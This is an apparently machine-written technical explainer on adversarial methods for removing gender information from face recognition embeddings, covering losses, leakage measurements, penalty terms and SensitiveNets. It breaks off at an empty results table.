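# Adversarial removal of gender information from face recognition: what it removes and what it costs in accuracy

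## Face recognition embeddings and the gender information in them

Nearly all current face recognition systems use a neural network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings are similar for photos of the same person and dissimilar for photos of different people. They also contain gender information. A classifier given only the embedding can usually tell whether the photo shows a woman or a man, even though the network was trained without gender labels. Adversarial removal methods aim to remove this information by training the recognition network, or a small network placed after it, against a gender classifier and penalising the network when the classifier succeeds.

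### From a photo to an embedding

Software first locates the face in the photo, then aligns, scales and crops it to a standard frame. Farzaneh (2021), in *ArcFace Knows the Gender, Too!*, used a typical network, which takes a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. An embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Two embeddings are similar when their arrows point in similar directions. This is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. A recognition system stores one embedding for each enrolled person and compares the embeddings of new photos with the stored ones. Embeddings are also called features, descriptors or templates.

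Engineers train the network as a classifier of identities. On top of the embedding sits one more layer, the head, which holds a list of 512 weights for every person in the training data. The head's score for a person is the cosine between the photo's embedding and that person's weights, and training adjusts the whole network until each photo scores highest for the right person. Ordinary classification of this kind exerts little pressure once the right person is ahead, so different people can end up close together in the space. Margin-based heads make the task harder on purpose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract a fixed margin $m$ from the right person's cosine during training. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the resulting loss for one photo as

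$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and the weights of the right person, $\theta_j$ the angle to the weights of another person $j$, and $s$ a scale factor.

Suppose a photo's embedding has a cosine of 0.70 with the right person's weights and 0.40 with those of the only other person in the training data, and let $s$ be 64. Without a margin, the loss is practically zero, so the photo has almost no effect on training. With a margin of 0.35, the right person's score falls to 0.35, which is below 0.40. The loss rises to about 3.2, and training moves the embedding closer to the right person's weights. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) adds the margin to the angle instead, replacing $\cos\theta_y - m$ with $\cos(\theta_y + m)$. With a margin of 0.5 radians, the cosine of 0.70 becomes 0.27.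 Most of the experiments on gender removal use networks with this head. Researchers call any such network "ArcFace", whatever its size and training photos, so two results for "ArcFace" may come from different networks.

The head has no use after training, because it can only name people from the training data, whereas a working system has to handle people who enrol later. Researchers call this the open-set setting, and it is why they test networks on people absent from the training photos. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, removed the final layer of their network and kept the 512 numbers from the layer below as the description of a face. A good network places photos of a new person close together and away from everyone else's. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition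 Models*, measured this on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of web photos. For one ArcFace network, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was 0.29 between photos of the same person and 0.996, almost exactly a right angle, between photos of different people.

### Identification and verification

In identification, the system searches its stored embeddings for the person in a new photo. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of photos whose nearest stored embedding belongs to the right person. If that is true for 188 of 200 test photos, rank-1 accuracy is 94%.

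In verification, the system decides whether two photos show the same person. It accepts the pair when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. For example, a test might have 10,000 pairs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person. The evaluator sets the threshold so that only 10 of the different-person pairs pass, which is a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$. If 950 of the same-person pairs pass at that threshold, the true match rate (TMR) at this FMR is 95%. The other 50 pairs are false non-matches, and some papers report their share, here 5%, instead of the TMR. Other papers call the TMR the true positive rate and the FMR the false positive rate.

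A TMR means little without its FMR, since lowering the threshold raises both. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a TMR of 97.6% at an FMR of $10^{-3}$ for an untreated ArcFace network and 96.3% at $10^{-4}$. It treats $10^{-3}$ and below as the operating range of verification systems. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst, 2025) also uses $10^{-3}$, citing guidelines from the European border agency Frontex. At $10^{-1}$, the system accepts one in ten pairs of different people as a match. Measuring low FMRs requires very many pairs. On RFW, a test set with four ethnic groups, the threshold for $10^{-3}$ depends on just 12 different-person pairs, so *TEMPER* reports no lower FMR for that set.

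Researchers studying gender removal often use three datasets. CelebA has more than 200,000 photos of over 10,000 celebrities, and each photo has 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" or "male". VGGFace2 has a training set of about 3.1 million photos of 8,631 people, which researchers use to train removal methods and the classifiers that test them. IJB-C has still photos and video frames of 3,531 people, which they use mainly for testing.

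### How well classifiers read gender from untreated embeddings

Gender in these experiments means a binary label in a dataset, female or male, not how people identify themselves. IJB-C comes with one label per person, whereas in LFW the label is the score of an automatic classifier. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, turned these scores into yes/no labels by inspecting sample images by hand. They discarded the ambiguous middle range of scores, which removed about half of the labels across all attributes.

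Terhörst and colleagues trained a neural network to predict many attributes at once from untreated embeddings, using different people in the training and test photos. Öztürk and colleagues made more recent measurements, as did Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020) made an older one on IJB-C in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*. Some of these papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, so guessing gives 50% whatever the proportion of women and men in the photos.

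| Source | Network | Test photos | Classifier | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öztürk and colleagues | ArcFace | IJB-C | best of four types | 96.0% (balanced) |
| Öztürk and colleagues | ArcFace | IJB-C | logistic regression | 65.1% (balanced) |
| Kaushik and colleagues | ArcFace | CelebSet | not specified | 98.1% |
| Kaushik and colleagues | ArcFace | Chicago Face Database | not specified | 95.3% |
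| Farzaneh | ArcFace | Kaggle gender dataset | support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 96.4% |
| Farzaneh | ArcFace | Kaggle gender dataset | logistic regression | 95.5% |
| Terhörst and colleagues | ArcFace | CelebA | neural network | 98.4% (balanced) |
| Terhörst and colleagues | FaceNet | CelebA | neural network | 98.9% (balanced) |
| Terhörst and colleagues | ArcFace | LFW | neural network | 83.9% (balanced) |
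| Terhörst and colleagues | FaceNet | LFW | neural network | 98.3% (balanced) |
| Dhar and colleagues | ArcFace | IJB-C | logistic regression | 76.0% |
| Dhar and colleagues | Crystalface | IJB-C | logistic regression | 80.5% |

Results on CelebSet deserve less weight than those of Öztürk and colleagues and of Terhörst and colleagues. CelebSet has some 72,000 photos but only 80 people, so a classifier trained on photos of these people could succeed by recognising them individually. The other two groups tested their classifiers on people outside the training data, and Öztürk and colleagues even excluded four IJB-C subjects who share a name with someone in VGGFace2. These results suggest that a capable classifier correctly predicts the gender of roughly 96 to 98% of people who were not in its training data.

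The low entries have explanations other than missing information. Logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary, and it reached 65.1% on the same IJB-C embeddings from which a neural network reached 95.8%. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the 83.9% on LFW to the small amount of training data left after they cleaned the labels, and to the more complex patterns in ArcFace embeddings. They also warn that an attribute a classifier fails to learn may still be present in a form too complicated for that classifier or the available data.

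### Why the information is there

The training loss pushes the embeddings of different people apart but does not otherwise constrain how they are arranged relative to each other. Leroy and colleagues point out that a random arrangement would do equally well. Yet when they projected the embeddings of CelebA photos onto a plane, women and men fell into visibly separate regions.

To find out which attributes shape the embedding space, they took about 30 photos of each of 1,965 celebrities. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, they compared the distances between people who share the attribute with the distances between people who differ in it. A large difference means that the attribute shapes the space. They also measured how much each attribute varies across one person's photos. Smiling varies a lot, while the "male" label hardly varies at all. In all five networks, the attributes that vary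 least within a person shape the space most, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66. A simple explanation is that training favours facial properties that stay the same across one person's photos but differ between people, because these help to tell people apart. The visible differences between women and men are of this sort.

Hill and colleagues found the same organisation under laboratory conditions. They rendered laser scans of 70 male and 70 female heads from five viewpoints and under two kinds of lighting, and passed the 1,400 images through a network trained on ordinary photos. The embeddings formed roughly two clusters by gender, with the individual people inside each cluster. A linear classifier predicted gender with 98.2% accuracy. Differences in how men and women are usually photographed, such as a different portrait style for actresses, cannot account for this result, because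 viewpoint and lighting were the same for all heads.

Permanence only partly explains which attributes the embeddings encode. Terhörst and colleagues could also read eyeglasses and hats from them with more than 90% balanced accuracy, although a recognition network should ideally ignore both. In CelebA, almost all the people wearing lipstick or heavy makeup are labeled female, so a gender classifier trained on these photos may rely partly on traces of makeup.

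### Two reasons for removing it

One reason to remove gender information is privacy. Anyone who obtains stored embeddings, by theft or because an organisation shares them, can run a classifier on them and learn things people never disclosed. Kaushik and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a user sends an embedding to a cloud service for recognition and the provider also infers other attributes. Terhörst and colleagues object that people who agree to recognition have not agreed to an analysis of their other characteristics. A face photo usually shows gender anyway, so the threat mainly concerns embeddings that circulate without the photo. Other attributes are also at risk. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) lists race and age as well, and Öztürk and colleagues predicted a four-group ethnicity label from untreated embeddings with 90.0% balanced accuracy,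 compared with 25% for guessing.

The other reason is the hope of closing the accuracy gap, which is recognition accuracy on men minus that on women. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) reports that studies have usually found lower accuracy for women, both with deep networks and with earlier methods. Using ArcFace on IJB-C, Dhar and colleagues measured a TMR of 82% for men and 74% for women at the very strict FMR of $10^{-6}$, and 97% and 96% at $10^{-3}$.

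The size and direction of the gap depend on the photos. Groß and colleagues found that ArcFace, at an FMR of $10^{-3}$, missed 3.4% of same-person pairs for men and 4.2% for women on Adience, a collection of unconstrained photos. On LFW, it missed 2.6% for men and 2.4% for women.

Dhar and colleagues suppose that readable gender information contributes to the gap, and that an embedding with less of it would treat women and men more equally. Their initial evidence was a comparison of two untreated networks, ArcFace and Crystalface, which use different losses. Gender was harder to read from ArcFace embeddings, and ArcFace had the smaller gap at three of the four FMRs they tested. At $10^{-6}$ it had the larger gap, 8 points compared with 4 for Crystalface. The causes of the gap are in dispute, and this comparison is weak evidence for a causal claim because it covers only two networks, which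 also differ in their training data.

A system can achieve one of these aims without the other. Even if no classifier could recover gender from the embeddings, the system could still miss more matches for women, for instance if their photos varied more in makeup and hairstyle. An operator could also equalise the false match rates of women and men by setting separate thresholds, which would leave gender fully readable in the stored embeddings.

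## How a gender classifier is turned into a training penalty

A gender classifier takes the embedding of a photo and outputs a probability, for example 97% male. Adversarial removal uses this probability to penalize the encoder, the network that produces the embedding. The classifier, called the adversary, trains alongside the encoder and adapts as the embeddings change.

### The two-player game

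Let $x$ be a photo, $g$ its gender label and $z = f_\theta(x)$ the embedding from an encoder with weights $\theta$. The adversary, with weights $\phi$, assigns the probability $q_\phi(g \mid z)$ to the correct gender. Its side of the game is ordinary classification, in which it minimises its average loss over the training photos:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\phi(g \mid z)\right]$$

This loss is close to zero when the adversary is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The encoder minimises a different sum:

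$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; L_{\text{id}}(\theta,\psi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[T\big(q_\phi(\cdot \mid z)\big)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{id}}$ is the recognition loss, such as the margin loss of CosFace or ArcFace, and $\psi$ denotes the weights of its head. $T$ is a term that grows when the adversary succeeds, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is normal recognition training, and raising $\lambda$ trades recognition accuracy for a lower penalty. The recognition loss is necessary because, as *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) points out, the encoder could otherwise minimize the penalty trivially by giving every photo the same embedding. This failure, known as representation collapse, removes identity along with gender.

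The two sides take turns:

```
repeat until training ends:
    # adversary's turn: encoder fixed
    take a batch of photos with gender labels
    z = encoder(photos)
    adjust the adversary to lower  -log P(correct gender | z)

    # encoder's turn: adversary fixed
    take a batch of photos with identity labels
    z = encoder(photos)
    adjust encoder and head to lower
        recognition loss + penalty weight * T(adversary(z))

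keep the encoder, discard the adversary and the head
```

The adversary's weights stay fixed during the encoder's turn, but they determine how the embeddings move. The software calculates how a small change to each number in the embedding would affect the penalty, then uses the result to adjust the encoder's weights. If the adversary relies mainly on one direction in the embedding space, the encoder learns to shift embeddings along that direction.

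Training schedules vary. Edwards and Storkey alternate one encoder step with one adversary step, while Öztürk and colleagues train the adversary for three steps per encoder step. Dhar and colleagues train the encoder on identity alone, then the adversary on gender, and then alternate between the two, so that the penalty never comes from an untrained classifier.

### Gradient reversal and censored representations

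The technique came to gender removal from domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a network trained on labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic street signs, to work on unlabelled real photos. They attached a classifier that predicted which collection an image came from, and trained the network to make this classifier fail. If the features no longer reveal an image's origin, a predictor trained on one collection is more likely to work on the other. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, added a fuller theoretical justification and further applications, including recognizing pedestrians across datasets.

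Replace the origin of the image by gender, and write $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's loss and $\mu$ for the step size. Their update rules then become

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{id}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \phi}$$

The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, which makes gender harder to read from the embedding. Standard training software, however, moves all weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the adversary still has to lower its own. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on its way back to the encoder.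 A single pass can then update both the encoder and the adversary.

Edwards and Storkey were inspired by this work and applied it to sensitive attributes. In one experiment, they used census records of 45,222 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, from a representation meant to hide gender. In another, they removed surnames printed on photos of faces. Their loss has three weighted parts: the error in reconstructing the input, the error in the prediction task, and the adversary's success. In face recognition, the prediction task is to identify the person. Edwards and Storkey trace the idea of training a representation against a predictor to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) later described the same arrangement as a three-player game, with the network that performs the main task as a separate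 player.

### Four forms of the encoder's term

The adversary's loss is much the same in all these methods, whereas the encoder's term $T$ takes several forms. The oldest is the adversary's loss with its sign reversed:

$$T_{\text{rev}} = \log q_\phi(g \mid z)$$

Both sides then compete over a single quantity, and the two minimisations become one min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\,\max_{\phi}\; L_{\text{id}}(\theta,\psi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(g \mid z)\right]$$

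Dhar and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and an even split. In their full method, the encoder faces several adversaries and the penalty comes from the one with the largest term. For a single adversary with outputs $P(\text{male})$ and $P(\text{female})$, the term is

$$T_{50/50} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{male}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{female})$$

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which measures how undecided it is. Since the encoder minimises, the term is the negative entropy:

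$$T_{\text{ent}} = P(\text{male})\log P(\text{male}) + P(\text{female})\log P(\text{female})$$

Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, pick one gender $s$ and push the adversary towards that answer for every photo:

$$T_{\text{fix}} = \log\left(1 + \left|0.9 - P(s)\right|\right)$$

Suppose the adversary assigns a man's photo $P(\text{male}) = 0.97$. The table gives each term, in natural logarithms, for this case, for an adversary that gives both genders equal probability, and for one that is confidently wrong. The last column gives the size of each term's slope with respect to the adversary's raw score, the number it converts into a probability. A larger slope pushes the encoder harder.

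| Term for a man's photo | P(male) = 0.97 | P(male) = 0.5 | P(male) = 0.03 | Slope at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-reversed loss | −0.03 | −0.69 | −3.51 | 0.03 |
| Cross-entropy to 50/50 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| Negative entropy | −0.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Fixed answer, s = female | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fixed answer, s = male | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The sign-reversed loss keeps falling after the adversary becomes undecided, from −0.69 when it gives the correct gender a probability of 0.5 to −3.51 at 0.03, so it rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong. An encoder could move men's embeddings to where the adversary expects women, and vice versa. The adversary would then give $P(\text{male}) = 0.03$ for every man and 0.97 for every woman, and the loss would be −3.51. But the embeddings would still contain all the gender information,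 because swapping the two labels would give the correct gender for everyone, and the adversary would learn the swap in its next turns. The 50/50 cross-entropy and the negative entropy don't reward this, because both are lowest at 0.5 and equally high at 0.97 and 0.03.

Roy and Boddeti make this argument with three categories. If the correct category has a probability of 0.33, the sign-reversed loss is the same whether the other two have probabilities of 0.17 and 0.5 or 0.33 each, although the first prediction is more informative. With two genders, one probability determines the other, so this cannot happen, but the problem of confident wrong answers remains.

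Edwards and Storkey observed that an adversary gives the encoder only weak gradients when it is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor. The weak gradients follow from the slope of the sign-reversed loss, which is one minus the probability of the correct gender. At a probability of 0.97 the slope is 0.03, so the loss pushes the encoder least where gender is easiest to read. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Ganin and Lempitsky considered training the encoder on swapped labels instead, with the term $-\log(1 - q_\phi(g \mid z))$, but saw no significant improvement in their experiments. This term raises the slope at 0.97 to 0.97 but still rewards confident wrong answers.

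The fixed answer affects photos of men and women differently. With $s$ = male, a man's photo that the adversary classifies as male with probability 0.97 has a penalty term of only 0.07, which would rise to 0.34 if that probability fell to 0.5. The penalty therefore acts mostly on photos of women.

The terms also differ in scale. For two genders, the negative entropy ranges from −0.69 to 0, while the sign-reversed loss has no lower limit and the 50/50 cross-entropy has no upper limit. Penalty weights are therefore not comparable between papers that use different terms.

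Roy and Boddeti emphasise that the entropy term contains no gender label. This is a practical advantage because the encoder can also learn from unlabelled photos, although the adversary still needs labelled ones. The 50/50 cross-entropy and the fixed answer have the same advantage.

Roy and Boddeti compared the entropy term with the sign-reversed loss by freezing each finished encoder and training a new classifier, an attacker, on its output. In one test, the encoder had to preserve the identity of 38 people photographed under five lighting directions while hiding the direction of the light. Both versions identified the person correctly in 89% of photos. The attacker recognised the lighting in 40% of cases with the entropy term and 57% with the sign-reversed loss, compared with 20% for guessing. Roy and Boddeti took the figure for the sign-reversed loss from earlier work instead of running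 it again. On the census records, with gender as the hidden attribute, the attacker reached 65.5% with the entropy term and 67.7% with the sign-reversed loss. About two thirds of the people in these records are men, so always answering "man" would do about as well, and the difference is weak evidence for either method. The results favour the entropy term, but none of the experiments involved recognising thousands of people.

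### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

In theory, the game can remove gender completely. Assume half of the photos show women and half show men, and the adversary always gives the true probability of each gender for a given embedding. Roy and Boddeti prove that predicting these probabilities is the adversary's best strategy against a fixed encoder. The average entropy of its predictions is then the conditional entropy $H(G \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about gender $G$ that remains once the embedding $Z$ is known.

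Mutual information measures how much the embedding reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(G;Z) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z)$$

With balanced classes, the uncertainty beforehand is $H(G) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Rearranging gives the identity that Öztürk and colleagues state for the entropy term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T_{\text{ent}}\right] = -H(G \mid Z) = I(G;Z) - \log 2$$

Lowering the term therefore lowers the gender information by the same amount. If a perfect adversary gave a probability of 0.97 or 0.03 for every photo, the average term would be −0.13 and the mutual information about 0.56, roughly four fifths of the maximum. The term reaches its minimum of −0.69 only when the mutual information is zero. Embeddings of women and men then follow the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

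The flaw in the sign-reversed loss also disappears against a perfect adversary. When such an adversary assigns a gender 97% probability, that gender is correct 97% of the time, so the average of $\log q_\phi(g \mid z)$ is also $-H(G \mid Z)$. The encoder would gain nothing by swapping the positions of women and men, because the adversary would already have swapped its labels. The 50/50 cross-entropy has a different value, but both losses reach their minimum when gender and embedding are independent.

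The fixed answer is an exception because the theory does not support it, whatever results it achieves against an imperfect adversary. A perfect adversary's probabilities must average 0.5 over balanced photos, so $P(s)$ cannot be 0.9 for all of them. If $P(s) = 0.5$ for every photo, the average term is 0.34. The encoder does better, with an average of 0.29, if $P(s)$ is 0.9 for five ninths of the photos and 0 for the rest, but a classifier would then still predict gender correctly for 94% of the photos.

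Edwards and Storkey derive a related guarantee for decisions based on the representation. If the best classifier in some family predicts gender with a balanced accuracy of 60%, then no yes/no classifier in that family can answer "yes" for women and men at rates that differ by more than 20 percentage points. The guarantee depends on the best classifier in the family, which training may not find. It also limits differences in "yes" rates rather than error rates, so it does not directly limit the accuracy gap in face recognition.

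### Why real training breaks the guarantee

A real adversary only approximates the true probabilities, so a low penalty may reflect the adversary's weakness. An adversary that outputs 50% for every photo gives the entropy term its best possible value, however much gender information the embeddings contain. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) likewise concludes that, for adversarial methods in general, a representation trained to hide an attribute from a weak adversary may still reveal it to a stronger one.

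The adversary also adapts to changes in the encoder with a delay. Suppose gender can be read from either of two directions in the embedding space, and the adversary uses only the first. The encoder can erase the first direction and leave the second untouched. The adversary's predicted probabilities then drift to 50% and the penalty falls to its minimum, although a new classifier could still read gender from the second direction as accurately as before. In later updates the adversary may learn to use the second direction, but while the encoder erases it, gender information can return to the first.

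Roy and Boddeti studied this circling in a model small enough to plot, with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the main-task classifier. With the main task switched off, the sign-reversed loss made the weights rotate around the solution without reaching it, while the entropy term made them converge to it. With a different formula for the adversary, both versions converged. The example shows that training with the sign-reversed loss can fail to converge even in a trivial case, but it does not establish that the entropy term converges in large networks. Edwards and Storkey call alternating updates a heuristic with no formal guarantee of convergence, and rely on the good results that many papers have had with it.

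Even if the adversary were perfect before every encoder step, the gradient of the entropy term would generally differ from the gradient of the true conditional entropy, as Öztürk and colleagues point out. The identity holds for an adversary that changes as soon as the embeddings change, but in practice the encoder calculates its step with the adversary frozen. The sign-reversed loss avoids this problem when the adversary is at its optimum, because small changes to the adversary's weights then have no first-order effect on its loss, and freezing it makes no difference for a very small step. The sign-reversed loss therefore gives the right direction when the adversary is close to its optimum, but it can give the wrong one when the adversary is far from it. It also rewards wrong answers, which the entropy term does not.

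Öztürk and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only as a stand-in for mutual information, and base every claim about leakage on attackers trained after the method is finished. In one variant, the adversary's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8%, but an attacker trained afterwards still reached at least 62.2%. Such a gap was more likely because that variant applied the penalty to a noisy version of the embedding rather than to the one it stored.

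In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) argue that the adversary is unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. They minimise a single information-theoretic objective directly and report results that match or exceed those of adversarial methods on fairness tasks. This avoids alternating between updates to the encoder and the adversary, but it still relies on a bound in place of the mutual information itself.

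### Retraining the network or transforming its embeddings

The same penalty can act on the whole recognition network or only on a small network that processes its output. In end-to-end removal, the gradient of the penalty passes through all layers, back to the first, so the network can learn different facial features from the start. This requires the training photos, their identity labels, and enough computing power to train tens of millions of weights.

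Post-hoc removal leaves the recognition network unchanged. It runs the training photos through the network once, stores the embeddings and trains a small transform on them. Dhar and colleagues use a single layer that reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to 256, followed by a simple nonlinear function, with about 131,000 weights in total. Morales and colleagues stack linear layers of 1,024 units, train them one after another and retrain the gender classifier after each. They needed at least three layers in their experiments. They also note that the gender-labelled photos can come from a different and much smaller dataset than the identity-labelled ones.

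For a system already in use, the decisive difference between retraining the network and adding a post-hoc transform is whether people have to be enrolled again. Embeddings from a retrained network are not comparable with the old ones, so, as Öztürk and colleagues note, everyone has to be re-enrolled, which requires a stored or new photo of each person. With a post-hoc transform, the operator can convert the stored embeddings without any photos, and send each new photo through the old network and then the transform. The privacy benefit depends on deleting the original embeddings afterwards, since gender can still be predicted from them.

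A post-hoc transform works only from the original network's embedding, so it cannot recover features of the photo that the network discarded. If the network mixed the features that identify a person with those that reveal gender, the transform has to separate them or lose both. End-to-end training is less constrained, but it is of little use to an operator who cannot re-enrol millions of people.

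## Penalising one gender: the fixed-answer penalty

The fixed-answer penalty pushes the adversary to predict the same gender for every photo. Its main example is SensitiveNets, which Morales and colleagues published in 2019. They wanted embeddings that reveal neither gender nor ethnicity, and expected the added privacy to make decisions fairer. They measured recognition accuracy only for women and men together. A later experiment measured it for each gender separately and showed that the choice of fixed answer largely determines which gender loses more accuracy.

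### How SensitiveNets works

Morales and colleagues left the recognition network unchanged, a ResNet-50 with 41 million weights, and trained a stack of linear layers on its embeddings. To preserve identity they used a triplet loss instead of a classification head. A triplet consists of a photo A, another photo P of the same person, and a photo N of someone else. With $r_A$, $r_P$ and $r_N$ for the transformed embeddings, the loss is

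$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; \|r_A - r_P\|^2 - \|r_A - r_N\|^2 + m\right)$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.2. If the squared distance is 0.5 to the photo of the same person and 0.6 to the photo of the other person, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the other person is at least 0.2 further away. Morales and colleagues trained on about 100,000 difficult triplets, in which the untreated embeddings did not yet meet this margin.

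Their paper prints the formula without the maximum. In that form, the loss keeps rewarding larger distances even for triplets that already meet the margin. Öztürk and colleagues, who reimplemented the method because there is no public code, tried both forms with one layer and no gender penalty. The TMR at an FMR of $10^{-3}$ was 2.1% with the printed form and 95.6% with the maximum. The omission is probably a misprint, since the published recognition results would otherwise be hard to explain.

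The fixed-answer term appears in the loss three times, once for each photo in the triplet. With "male" as the fixed answer, the term is smallest when the adversary, which Morales and colleagues call a sensitivity detector, gives "male" a probability of 0.9. To remove ethnicity as well, they alternated this term with a similar one that pushes a second detector towards one ethnic group. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) applies the penalty to the automated screening of job applicants, again with "male" as the fixed answer.

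The loss has no penalty weight, so the number of layers is the main setting an operator can vary. A stack of linear layers is still a single linear map, so, as Öztürk and colleagues point out, five layers can represent nothing that one layer cannot. Each extra layer adds another round of training against a new detector.

Morales and colleagues built their training set, DiveFace, from more than 120,000 Flickr photos of 24,000 people. It contains 4,000 people in each of six groups, one for each gender in each of three broad ethnic categories. They trained the detector on three photos of each of 3,000 people and drew the triplets from the remaining 21,000. These data had equal numbers of women and men.

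### What "60 to 80%" means

Morales and colleagues summarise their results as a 60 to 80% drop in the performance of gender and ethnicity detectors, with a drop of only 5% in face verification. They measured verification on LFW. They trained three types of attacker on 9,000 images and tested them on 1,800 others to measure what information remained in the transformed embeddings.

| Task | Classifier | Before | After | Guessing | Reduction |
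|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | distance threshold | 98.4% | 95.8% | 50% | 5.4% |
| Gender | neural network | 97.7% | 58.8% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Gender | support vector machine | 96.2% | 56.3% | 50% | 86.4% |
| Gender | random forest | 95.1% | 54.6% | 50% | 89.8% |
| Ethnicity | neural network | 98.8% | 55.1% | 33% | 66.4% |
| Ethnicity | support vector machine | 98.2% | 54.1% | 33% | 67.6% |
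| Ethnicity | random forest | 97.3% | 53.5% | 33% | 68.1% |

The last column is the share of a classifier's advantage over guessing that disappears:

$$\text{Reduction} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - \text{guessing}}$$

For the neural network that predicts gender, this is $(97.7 - 58.8)/(97.7 - 50)$, or 81.5%. The summary's 60 to 80% fits the ethnicity results, but the reductions for gender are slightly larger, at 82 to 90%.

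The formula is appropriate for the attackers, because an accuracy of 50% is worthless to them, but it makes the loss in verification look small. Verification accuracy fell by 2.6 points, while the error rate more than doubled, from 1.6% to 4.2%. Accuracy on LFW is also a poor indicator of the TMR at the strict FMRs at which verification systems operate.

Gender was easier to read from photos in another dataset, CelebA, where the three types of attacker reached 98 to 99.5% before the transform and 65 to 67% after it. In a later test by Öztürk and colleagues, stronger attackers reached a balanced accuracy of 94.8% after five layers, compared with 96.0% on untreated embeddings.

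Morales and colleagues' evidence on fairness comes from tasks other than recognition. In one, they trained a classifier to detect smiling, using CelebA photos chosen so that most smiling people were women and most of the others were men. On a balanced test set, this classifier detected 93.8% of smiling women but only 79.3% of smiling men. With gender removed from the embeddings, the figures were 90.9% and 84.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.4%. Removing gender helped because it was a misleading clue to whether someone was smiling. In recognition, gender is a valid clue, because a photo of a woman cannot match any of the enrolled men, so the smiling result is a poor guide to how removing gender affects recognition.

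### Measuring women and men separately

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested several methods meant to make deep networks treat groups equally, including a version of SensitiveNets. They trained face recognition networks on more than 185,000 CelebA photos of 9,177 people (5,119 women and 4,058 men). The test set had 9,177 photos of 1,000 other people (513 women and 487 men).

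Testing on new people was essential. One of the other methods gave women a larger margin in the CosFace loss during training. It reduced the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on held-out photos of people from the training set, but increased it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people the network had never seen.

For the adversarial experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues used two recognition networks with CosFace heads, ResNet-18 and the much deeper ResNet-152. On the embeddings they trained a removal network of four layers and an adversary of three, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. If $z_i$ is the original embedding of photo $i$, $r(z_i)$ the transformed one and $y_i$ the person's identity, the removal network minimises

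$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{id}}\big(r(z_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \log\left(1 + \left|0.9 - P\big(s \mid r(z_i)\big)\right|\right)$$

Here $s$ is the fixed answer and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Unlike SensitiveNets, this version has nonlinear layers, an adjustable penalty weight and a CosFace loss in place of the triplets. The training data also contain more women than men.

The table gives ResNet-152's rank-1 accuracy on the 1,000 new people and the adversary's accuracy at predicting gender. The first column shows which gender's photos the penalty applies to.

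| Penalised gender | Penalty weight | Men | Women | Accuracy gap | Adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
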